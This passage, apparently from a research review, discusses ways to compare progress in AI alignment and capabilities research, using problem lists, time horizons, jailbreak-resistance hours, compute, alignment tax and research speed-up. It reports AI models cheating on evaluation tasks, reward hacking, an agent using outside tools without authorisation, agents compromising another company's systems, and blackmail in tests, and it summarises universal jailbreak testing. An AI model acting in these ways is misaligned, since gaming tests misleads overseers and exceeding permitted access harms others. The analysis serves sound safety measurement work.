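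Pairs that mix an alignment result with a capabilities result raise a harder problem, because judges must decide why a result matters. A large advance in capabilities may matter because it is useful or because it is dangerous. Asking which result brought its own field closer to its goal would avoid this problem, but the answer would depend on how far away each judge thinks the goals are. Paired comparison therefore still relies on a common unit, but each judge chooses their own and doesn't have to state it.

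The judges would also have to know both fields. A specialist in training large models may not be able to tell an important alignment result from a well-publicised one, and an alignment researcher may misjudge a new training method. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic concepts in AI safety. The pool of suitable judges is probably small, and many of them will have chosen their careers because of their existing beliefs about AI risk. A trial should record each judge's background. If judges from the two fields agreed when comparing results within one field but disagreed when comparing results across fields, the exchange rate would be a matter of opinion.

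Recent results would be the hardest to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, and the value of an alignment method from 2026 may depend on whether it works on systems that don't exist yet. Judges also can't assess capabilities research that companies keep secret.

Apparently no one has published an attempt to compare alignment and capabilities results in this way. In the related *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers rated 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Their ratings help funders choose between future directions in one field, but don't measure how much past work in either field achieved. A trial that compared alignment results only with one another would be much easier to run than one that compared them with capabilities results, and it could show whether the best alignment work is becoming more important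 each year.

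## Lists of open problems

Another way to measure progress is to take a list of a field's open problems from some past date and count how many have been solved since. The result is a share, such as 10 out of 23, so two fields can be compared without a common unit, provided that their lists are of similar difficulty and there is an agreed test for when a problem counts as solved.

### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

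In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers used lists of open problems to compare progress in philosophy and mathematics. Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

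Chalmers measures progress by how much experts converge on the correct answers over time. He counts only questions that were big at the start of the period. Disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so a list of today's big questions would make any field look as if it had made no progress.

Even in mathematics, counts of solved problems differ. By one count, mathematicians have solved ten of Hilbert's 23 problems, or 43 percent, but Chalmers told The Philosophers' Magazine that they had solved more than half. He may have included some of the partly solved ones.

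Critics mostly dispute the score for philosophy. Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved many old problems and moved on to new ones about the same topics. Descartes, for example, argued that thought couldn't be material because matter was nothing but extension in space. Later thinkers rejected that view of matter, so his argument failed. Philosophers still discuss how mind and matter are related, but Stoljar thinks they are asking a different question. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the 17th century. The score for philosophy therefore depends on when a reworded problem counts as new.

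Another objection is that questions leave philosophy once somebody finds a reliable way to answer them, as happened when psychology and linguistics became separate fields. Chalmers accepts that this explains part of the gap but thinks too few big questions have left philosophy to explain all of it. Alignment could lose credit in a similar way. Once a method for making models follow instructions works well, people may regard it as ordinary product engineering.

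### The main alignment lists

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but people can check only a few of its decisions.
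- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with ways of mopping and must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous in a factory.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revises this list, focusing on problems that were still unsolved after five years and adding new ones, such as unexpected abilities that emerge in very large models. Since every problem on it was open in 2021, it can serve as a starting point for a later count, but it doesn't show how much researchers had achieved by then.

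More recent lists are more specialised. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) covers only interpretability.

Arb Research linked many of the research agendas in its 2025 review to a standing list of "orthodox alignment problems", such as "Value is fragile and hard to specify". The links show which problems people are working on, but not how close they are to solving them. One problem on the list is that somebody else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first, which alignment research alone can't solve.

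### How the 2016 list has fared

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) is the closest thing to a published review of the 2016 list. It compares three of the five problems with real cases from the 2010s but doesn't score them.

Their main case for safe exploration is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after trips but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

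One example given for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson system, which was built to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on the project, which ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

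In the Uber case, a safety method existed but people failed to use it, so a fair score would again measure how well known methods work when developers apply them rather than count accidents.

Nobody seems to have scored all five problems that way. The table is a rough attempt, and someone else could reasonably move many entries by one step. It uses three standards: whether the problem is under control in the kinds of systems that existed in 2016, whether known methods are adequate in today's products, and whether anyone has shown those methods will work in more capable systems. Products have two columns because chat assistants and agents differ so much.

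| Problem | Systems of 2016 | Chat assistants today | Agents today | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Safe exploration | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Distributional shift | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Number of "yes" scores | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

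The systems of 2016 were mostly game-playing agents, robots, and programs that classified images or speech. Amodei and colleagues thought that reward hacking might not occur in such simple systems, or that developers could usually correct it without much harm. To keep exploration safe, developers could often hard-code a rule, such as one that made a robot helicopter climb whenever it got too close to the ground.

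Reinforcement learning from human feedback handles scalable oversight in simple tasks. People rate a sample of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted ratings replace human ones for most of the training. The 2016 paper includes a very similar proposal.

Side effects are harder. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a particular vase, but a solution has to work without a list of everything breakable. One idea is to penalise the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the room's current state $s_t$ and its initial state $s_0$. The robot would then try to undo or prevent changes made by anyone else. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

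Research on distributional shift aims for a model that usually does well on unfamiliar data and detects when it is doing badly. Developers can train on more varied data so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar, but this helps more with the first goal than the second.

Today's chat assistants mostly produce text and do most of their learning before release, so they have few chances to break things or explore dangerously. But the "yes" for side effects depends on a narrow definition. Raji and Dobbe also count loss of privacy and the exploitation of poorly paid data workers, which would change the score to "no".

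The other three problems remain in chat assistants. Training on people's approval can reward flattery, and people can rate answers well only if they can judge them. Chat assistants get lower AILuminate grades on adversarial prompts, which is a failure under distributional shift.

Agents do worse because they take actions and work on longer tasks. The cheating that Redwood Research describes is reward hacking, and Leike's "hard fuzzy tasks" are still difficult to oversee. GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised use of outside tools is close to a side effect in the 2016 paper's sense. Developers can let agents explore in isolated environments, but this is safe only if the isolation holds.

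**More capable systems.** Every entry in the last column is "no", partly because nobody can test a method on systems that don't exist yet. But some researchers also expect specific methods to fail on those systems. For example, Greenblatt expects current oversight to fail.

Two people can therefore agree on all the facts while one says that researchers have solved most of the 2016 list and the other says they have solved none of it. Giving half a point for "partly" doesn't remove the disagreement, because the totals would still fall from 4 out of 5 for the systems of 2016 to 1 for today's agents and 0 for more capable systems.

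### Problems with solutions a computer can check

Some capability lists leave much less room for judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult of 652 open ones. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check the proof.

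Fixing the list in advance also deals with selective reporting. Companies announce the open problems that their systems solve, but usually not how many they tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. With the Erdős list, they can divide the number of problems solved by the number on the list.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

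Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

| What counts | Problems solved | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each, at most $300 and 72 hours | 2 | 3% |
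| Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, using any method and budget, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

So the count depends on the standard here too, even though a computer can check whether a Lean proof works. Standards differ in who may try, how long they have and how much they may spend. The score also depends partly on luck if each problem gets only one attempt, since Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three.

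Alignment lists rarely specify a budget, though whether a method solves a problem can depend on one. An oversight method that needs ten hours of expert time per answer might be fine for checking a few important decisions but useless for training a model on millions of answers.

The Lean requirement can also hide mathematical progress. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in a plane, was 18 pages of ordinary prose. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the code.

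Another list, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), sorts open problems into tiers by significance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, each problem has its own program to check answers. This requires a solution that a program can test, such as a particular curve. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI estimates 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of this kind. Epoch AI also removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not have accepted a correct answer. A field can't reach 100 percent on such a list however good it gets, and the same may be true of alignment lists, since nobody has shown that every problem on them has a solution.

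### Tasks and properties

The Erdős list and the 2016 list contain different kinds of problem, so the fact that 17 Erdős problems are solved and no problem on the 2016 list is solved for agents may not show that alignment is far behind. An Erdős problem is a task that one success completes, while the 2016 list consists of properties, such as avoiding side effects, that a system has to keep showing in new situations.

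One can test this objection by writing a list of properties for capabilities research. Here are three that developers would like their models to have:

| Property | How far current models have it | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | They can pick up many new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on enormous amounts of data | Partly |
| Learning continually | They can take notes and look things up, but their built-in knowledge generally stays fixed until developers train them again | No |
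| Never inventing facts | They still do so sometimes | No |

The evidence for the first property is fairly strong. ARC-AGI gives a model a few worked examples of each puzzle and asks it to infer the rule. The current top model should score above 99 percent on it, according to the ECI formula.

The Erdős results illustrate the second. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, so none could have learned the new proofs in training. Future models may learn them, but only because developers will train those models on newer data.

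The low error rates of the best models on the hallucination leaderboard may be good enough for many products, but "never" is a much stricter standard.

Capabilities research has therefore not fully solved any of the three problems, despite the recent rise in ECI scores. Judged by this list, it appears to have made almost as little progress as alignment research, even though it is moving very fast.

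One can also write a list of alignment tasks and find quick successes. Anthropic's fix for blackmail in its tests of Claude models would be one. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed another such task, which was to train a system to balance a pole when it sees its reward in only a random tenth of the episodes. They already thought success was quite likely.

The objection is therefore largely right, and comparing the Erdős list with the 2016 list gives little evidence about which field is faster. One weakness of the test is that the three capability properties are on the list because they are hard, and adding "writes grammatical English" would have produced a success. A better test would have experts in each field write a list of tasks and a list of properties before anyone looked at the results.

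Scoring alignment only on tasks would still be a mistake, because a model could pass every test on a list and misbehave in a situation the list doesn't cover.

### New, reworded and unequal problems

Researchers keep finding new problems, which can make a successful field look worse. Suppose researchers start with ten open problems, solve four and discover ten more. They have solved 40 percent of the original list, but the number of open problems has risen from 10 to 16. The share of the original list solved is the better measure of what they achieved, while the current list is more useful for judging how much work is left.

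Removing solved problems creates a different distortion. Epoch AI may leave out Erdős problems that people solved before a new model's training cutoff, because the model could have memorised the proofs. This keeps the test fair, but the remaining problems will probably be harder on average. A later model could then score a lower percentage on the remaining problems than an earlier model did on the full list, even if the later model is better at mathematics.

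Rewording can change a score even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. It settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. In one of the others, the answer depended on what "density" meant. The system disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading remains open.

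Alignment problems are often stated vaguely, which leaves room to reword them. In 2016, reward hacking meant a robot covering up a mess. It now also includes a language model cheating on programming tests. Stoljar's argument suggests treating these as different problems, which would let researchers claim credit for solving the old one. But both have much the same cause, which is that the reward only approximates what the designer wants. It is therefore hard to call the original problem solved just because developers can control it in a simple robot.

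Problems also differ in size, and some overlap. Three of the 68 Erdős conjectures concern how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each number has its own conjecture. Proving any one would disprove the other two and so settle three items on the list. Another seven problems are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight could conceivably solve all seven, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

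Weights can correct for differences in size. Let $w_i$ be the importance of problem $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if researchers have solved it and 0 if they haven't. The weighted share is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If a field has solved three problems of weight 1 and has two of weight 10 left, it has solved 60 percent of its list by simple count but only 13 percent by weight. Weighting doesn't require a common unit, because the weights need to be consistent only within each list, but it does require agreement on which problems matter most. A researcher who thinks that almost everything depends on overseeing systems smarter than people will give scalable oversight most of the weight, and progress on the other four problems will barely change the score.

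## Expert time, compute and research speed-up as shared units

Scoring each field against its own list of problems avoids the need for a common unit. Another option is to use a quantity that people already measure in both fields. Expert time, computing power and the speed-up researchers get from AI are promising candidates because all three are on ratio scales.

### How long a task a model can do

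METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

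$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with this horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. They resemble work for a new freelancer more than work for someone who knows the project.

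Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) published these doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year instead of 17-fold.

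Measured growth in time horizons also depends on the success rate used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The horizon at a 50 percent success rate rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), an increase of 145 percent. At an 80 percent success rate, it rose from 49 to 70 minutes, an increase of 43 percent. Some of the difference may be noise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR finds very similar long-run trends at both success rates.

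METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take that long, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on some tasks. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR (2026) counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, 71 hours when METR left them out, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The capability score varies more than twentyfold depending on how METR counts cheating, which alignment research tries to prevent. If the next model were equally skilled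 but cheated less, its standard horizon could rise because some failures would become legitimate successes, and progress in alignment would then appear as progress in capabilities.

### How long a safeguard lasts

On the safety side, evaluators can measure how long an expert takes to get past a model's safeguards against misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for frontier models. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests.

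AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long testers took to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that safety is far ahead. A 40-fold rise in six months is a doubling time of about five weeks. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which is less than a twofold rise in six months. AISI has since found that it is doubling every few months, but even that is much slower.

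The comparison isn't sound, because two systems are too few to show a trend and AISI chose them from one of the most heavily defended areas. In the same round of work, basic, widely available attacks succeeded against some very recent systems. AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse and for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. AISI says progress can look rapid or very limited depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

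The number of hours a safeguard withstands attack also depends on how much effort its developer puts into it. AISI considers this effort the main factor, and model capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness to attack in its data. A jump from minutes to hours can therefore mean that researchers found a better method, or that a company adopted one that others already knew.

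Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does some of the searching, an attacker can use little of her own time and a lot of computing power. Both can be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the cost of defeating four leading models in tests on chemical, biological and cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, like METR's "at least 16 hours", so neither scale can currently track progress among the strongest systems.

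Developers often prefer to report refusal rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of resistance to cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell almost fivefold, but converting that drop into hours would require knowing how long an attacker would keep trying.

### Why the two kinds of hours differ

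Resistance and time horizons are both measured in hours, but subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number. It would be like subtracting the seven hours a safe resists a burglar from the seven hours of a locksmith's work that a robot can do.

The value of an hour also differs. A model with a seven-hour horizon can repeatedly do seven hours' worth of work, but safeguards that take seven hours to break may need to be broken only once, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness. With such a jailbreak, AISI's testers could extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

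The two measures also treat divisible work differently. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. It treats a search through a very large amount of material the same way. Some of the search for a jailbreak may also be divisible, with many attackers trying different ideas at once. If so, seven hours of resistance would overstate the difficulty by METR's standards.

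The two measures' percentage growth rates can still be compared, since both have a true zero. But even a reliable finding that resistance grew faster than horizons wouldn't show that alignment was keeping up, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still misreport its own work.

The hours would be directly comparable if evaluators measured an AI system's time horizon on defeating safeguards. If the system could do such tasks up to eight hours long, a safeguard that takes seven expert hours to defeat would probably fail against it. The measurement would require a separate set of tasks, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

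A closer alignment counterpart to the time horizon would be the longest task on which a model misbehaves in no more than, say, 1 percent of attempts. Evaluators could use the same tasks and the same human times for both measures. If a model could complete ten-hour tasks but behaved acceptably only on tasks of up to one hour, the difference would have a clear meaning. METR doesn't report horizons at a 99 percent success rate because it would need many more tasks, and a 1 percent limit on misbehaviour raises the same problem. The measure would also leave out any misbehaviour that the evaluators failed to notice.

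### Compute as a measure of gains and costs

Many advances in capabilities research let developers get the same performance from less compute. The compute-equivalent gain expresses such an advance as the increase in training compute that would have given the same improvement. Let $P_{\rm old}(C)$ be the performance that an old method gives with compute $C$, and $P_{\rm new}(C)$ the performance of a new one. The gain is the factor $k$ for which

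$$P_{\rm old}(kC) = P_{\rm new}(C).$$

For example, if a new method needs $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to match what the old one did with $3 \times 10^{24}$, the gain is threefold.

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one that is equally useful. In units of compute, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C_{\rm aligned}}{C_{\rm unaligned}} - 1.$$

If the aligned system needs 20 percent more compute, $\tau$ is 0.2. When a developer adopts both the threefold improvement and the safety method, the net gain is $3/1.2$, or 2.5-fold.

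Compute is therefore a true common unit for costs, and it can also express a tax as a delay. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* estimated that training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about ten weeks of progress would make up for a 20 percent tax.

Efficiency estimates can depend on how much compute researchers use in the comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Their advantage was thus about four times as large with 30 times as much compute. Researchers who measured it only in small experiments would have badly underestimated it for large models.

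Compute also matters after training. AISI spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The model then reached a 25 percent success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13 percent of the text-processing budget it had needed before. This is roughly an eightfold reduction in the compute needed to run the model, not to train it. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limit on an agent's compute during a test changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so an estimate of progress also depends on how much compute evaluators allow.

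Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency does not measure the best performance anyone can reach. Developers might need fewer and fewer resources to score 50 percent on a benchmark while the top score stays at 75 percent. It is also hard to tell whether a gain came from better algorithms, better data or more compute, particularly when some algorithms work better at larger scales.

### What the alignment tax leaves out

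The alignment tax on developers takes several forms. After OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, because extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI reports the benefits as percentages and the drawbacks as delays and inconvenience, so the tax can't be calculated in compute from its figures. Part of the delay was spent strengthening safeguards and containment, so it reflects broader safety work as well as alignment.

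The tax can also differ between uses of the same system. AISI suggests that kinds of misuse with few legitimate applications may be easier to block without harming ordinary users. A single figure for a model would average over these cases.

A falling tax shows that a method has become cheaper, not that it works. Suppose a company monitors its AI agents with a system that adds 20 percent to its compute bill and catches 90 percent of harmful actions. It then switches to one that adds 2 percent and catches 50 percent. The tax has fallen tenfold, but the share of harmful actions the system misses has risen fivefold. Removing the monitoring entirely would reduce the tax to zero.

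A rising tax can even be a sign of progress. If researchers had no way to check a certain kind of work and then found one that required a lot of expert time or compute, developers who adopted it would face a higher tax and have better oversight. Before the discovery, the tax on an adequately overseen system was undefined because no such system was available. The measure therefore leaves out unsolved problems, including those that worry alignment researchers most.

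A fairer counterpart to the compute-equivalent gain would hold the level of safety fixed and track the compute needed to reach it. If developers could keep harmful actions below one in a thousand with half the extra compute it took last year, that would be a twofold improvement. But this requires a reliable measure of harmful actions, which doesn't exist for the "hard fuzzy tasks" that Leike describes.

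### How much AI speeds up research

AI systems now do part of the work in both fields, so we can compare how much each field benefits. The speed-up factor is how many times faster people do a piece of research with AI help than without it. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research could benefit less because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Three of the 14 measures they propose for tracking the automation of AI research offer the most direct comparison between the fields.

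| Method | What it compares | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Task evaluations | AI performance on tasks typical of safety research and of capabilities research | Most existing tasks are software engineering; real research is messier; solutions may have leaked into training data; models soon reach the top score |
| Controlled trials | People, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | High cost; results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks; hard to compare over time |
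| Staff surveys | Time savings reported by safety teams and, for example, teams that train new models | Answers are subjective; work that AI has taken over completely may drop out |

Surveys and task evaluations are the easiest for companies to start with. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff by what percentage AI speeds up each kind of task and how many hours it saves them per week. Respondents may exaggerate the benefits of a new tool or understate those of a familiar one. If the alignment and capabilities teams made the same proportional error, comparing their answers would cancel it out, but their errors will probably differ if one team adopted the tools a year before the other.

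Task evaluations need more work on the safety side. Chan and colleagues want new tests for interpretability and red-teaming, since a test made up of coding problems mainly shows how well AI can write code. Coding skill also helps the two fields by different amounts. If AI speeds up a share $s$ of a project by a factor $k$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

$$f = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

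If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that is 80 percent coding finishes 3.6 times faster, while one that is 40 percent coding finishes only 1.6 times faster. These shares are invented, but the example shows why companies need to measure whole projects as well as individual tasks.

Speed-up factors have a useful property that hours and compute lack. Let $v_A$ and $v_C$ be the rates of progress in alignment and capabilities without AI help, each in its own unit, and let $f_A$ and $f_C$ be the speed-ups in those rates. AI changes the ratio of the two rates from

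$$\frac{v_A}{v_C} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{f_A}{f_C}\cdot\frac{v_A}{v_C}.$$

If alignment research speeds up twofold and capabilities research threefold, alignment's relative pace falls by a third, whatever the units of $v_A$ and $v_C$. We can therefore tell whether AI help is speeding up one field more than the other without a common unit. But the original ratio stays unknown, so we can't tell which field is progressing faster. The calculation also treats faster work as faster progress, although researchers who test the wrong ideas twice as quickly gain very little.

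### Two scores at one company

Anthropic published results in 2026 for AI work on both capabilities and alignment, but it scored them in different terms. On a capabilities task, Claude models had to make code for training an AI model run faster. The speed-up they achieved rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year. For alignment, Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers (AI systems set to do alignment research) on ten alignment failures. They mitigated all ten, and 28 human researchers covered seven.

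The 52-fold figure is a speed-up of the code, not of research. The faster code doesn't let a team complete 52 times as many projects, because people still have to decide what to train and work out what the results mean.

The two scales also behave differently as AI improves. Code can keep getting faster until it reaches the limits of the hardware, but the number of mitigated failures can't exceed ten. The count also treats a failure that barely meets the standard for "mitigated" the same as one that disappears.

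Their baselines also differ. The coding score compares the finished code with the code the model started from, while the alignment result compares AI systems with people. It would be a mistake to divide ten by seven and compare the resulting 1.4 with 52.

Measuring alignment and capabilities progress in expert time could make them easier to compare. Anthropic could estimate how many hours skilled people need to reach a given code speed-up, and how many they need to mitigate each alignment failure to the same standard. Both results would be in hours of human research work. They still wouldn't measure how much the work mattered to its field, since a hundred hours on a minor fault would count the same as a hundred hours on a central one.

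### One score for both fields

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* puts both fields on one scale by forecasting which areas of research will first become ten times faster thanks to AI. The author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make automation easier. The ratings combine the author's judgement with answers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but give the author's judgement more weight.

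The table shows the average of the post's ratings for each field. Higher numbers mean that a factor makes automation easier.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| More limited by labour than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
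| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research scores higher overall, mainly because it has clearer feedback. Safety research's main advantage is that it depends less on compute, so extra AI labour should help it more. The two fields' scores also overlap. Improving pre-training algorithms, a capabilities area, scores 5.37, which is below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

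This is a forecast, and the author, who spent about a week on the model, calls it highly uncertain. The result is sensitive to the weights. If the weight for compute rose from 2.5 to about 5.4, the two fields would tie. If all seven factors counted equally, capabilities would lead by much more, with 7.0 to alignment's 4.3. The ratings have no fixed relationship to time saved, so a score of 6.45 doesn't mean a speed-up 24 percent larger than a score of 5.21.

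One commenter disputes the near-tie on task length. Capabilities researchers need to test whether a new model is better, which can take a long time when the tasks are week-long. Many alignment projects could still use tasks that last minutes or hours, so their feedback might stay quick as models improve. The author was willing to defer on that point but still thought clear feedback mattered most. The post suggests replacing the ratings with measurements from repeated experiments on how much AI tools speed up researchers in different areas. Chan and colleagues propose similar trials.

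## Capability level and risk as shared scales

Hours, compute and speed-up factors describe the work done in each field. Theorists have also tried to compare the fields by what that work changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith places both fields on a scale of AI capability, and the economist Li Gan measures both by their effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

### The capability frontier and the safety range

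*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats the power of AI systems as one rough quantity that covers both their abilities and what their developers let them do. On this scale, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it can develop or deploy safely. Capabilities research pushes the frontier up, safety research extends the range, and the goal is to keep the frontier inside the range.

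This gives all three readings of "lag" a clear meaning. Let $F$ be the frontier and $R$ the upper edge of the safety range. Safety is behind on distance if $R < F$, behind on speed if $R$ rises more slowly than $F$, and behind on arrival if $F$ reaches superintelligence before $R$ does.

Suppose somebody could place both the capability frontier and the edge of the safety range on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the frontier was at 170 and gaining 14 points a year, while the edge was at 180 and gaining 9. Safety would be 10 points ahead but advancing more slowly, so the frontier would leave the safety range in two years.

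Comparing the speeds of capabilities and safety research in points on a capability scale requires a point to mean the same everywhere on the scale, because the highest level anyone has built and the highest level developers can handle safely are moving through different parts of it. Measuring safety's lead in months avoids this requirement. If developers learn to handle one level of capability safely 12 months before anyone builds it, and the next level only 4 months before, safety's lead has shrunk by 8 months, however one scores capability.

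Safety is a matter of degree, so the edge of the range depends on the chance of failure people accept. Carlsmith notes that the model works with any standard, but two people with different standards will disagree about whether the frontier has left the range. It's also unclear whether "able to" refers to what a company could do if it applied every known method well or to what it would manage under commercial pressure, though the first reading is better for judging research.

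The safety range also depends on factors other than alignment. Among these factors, Carlsmith includes restrictions on what AI systems can do and efforts to make the wider world harder to attack, so better cybersecurity could extend the range without making any model better aligned.

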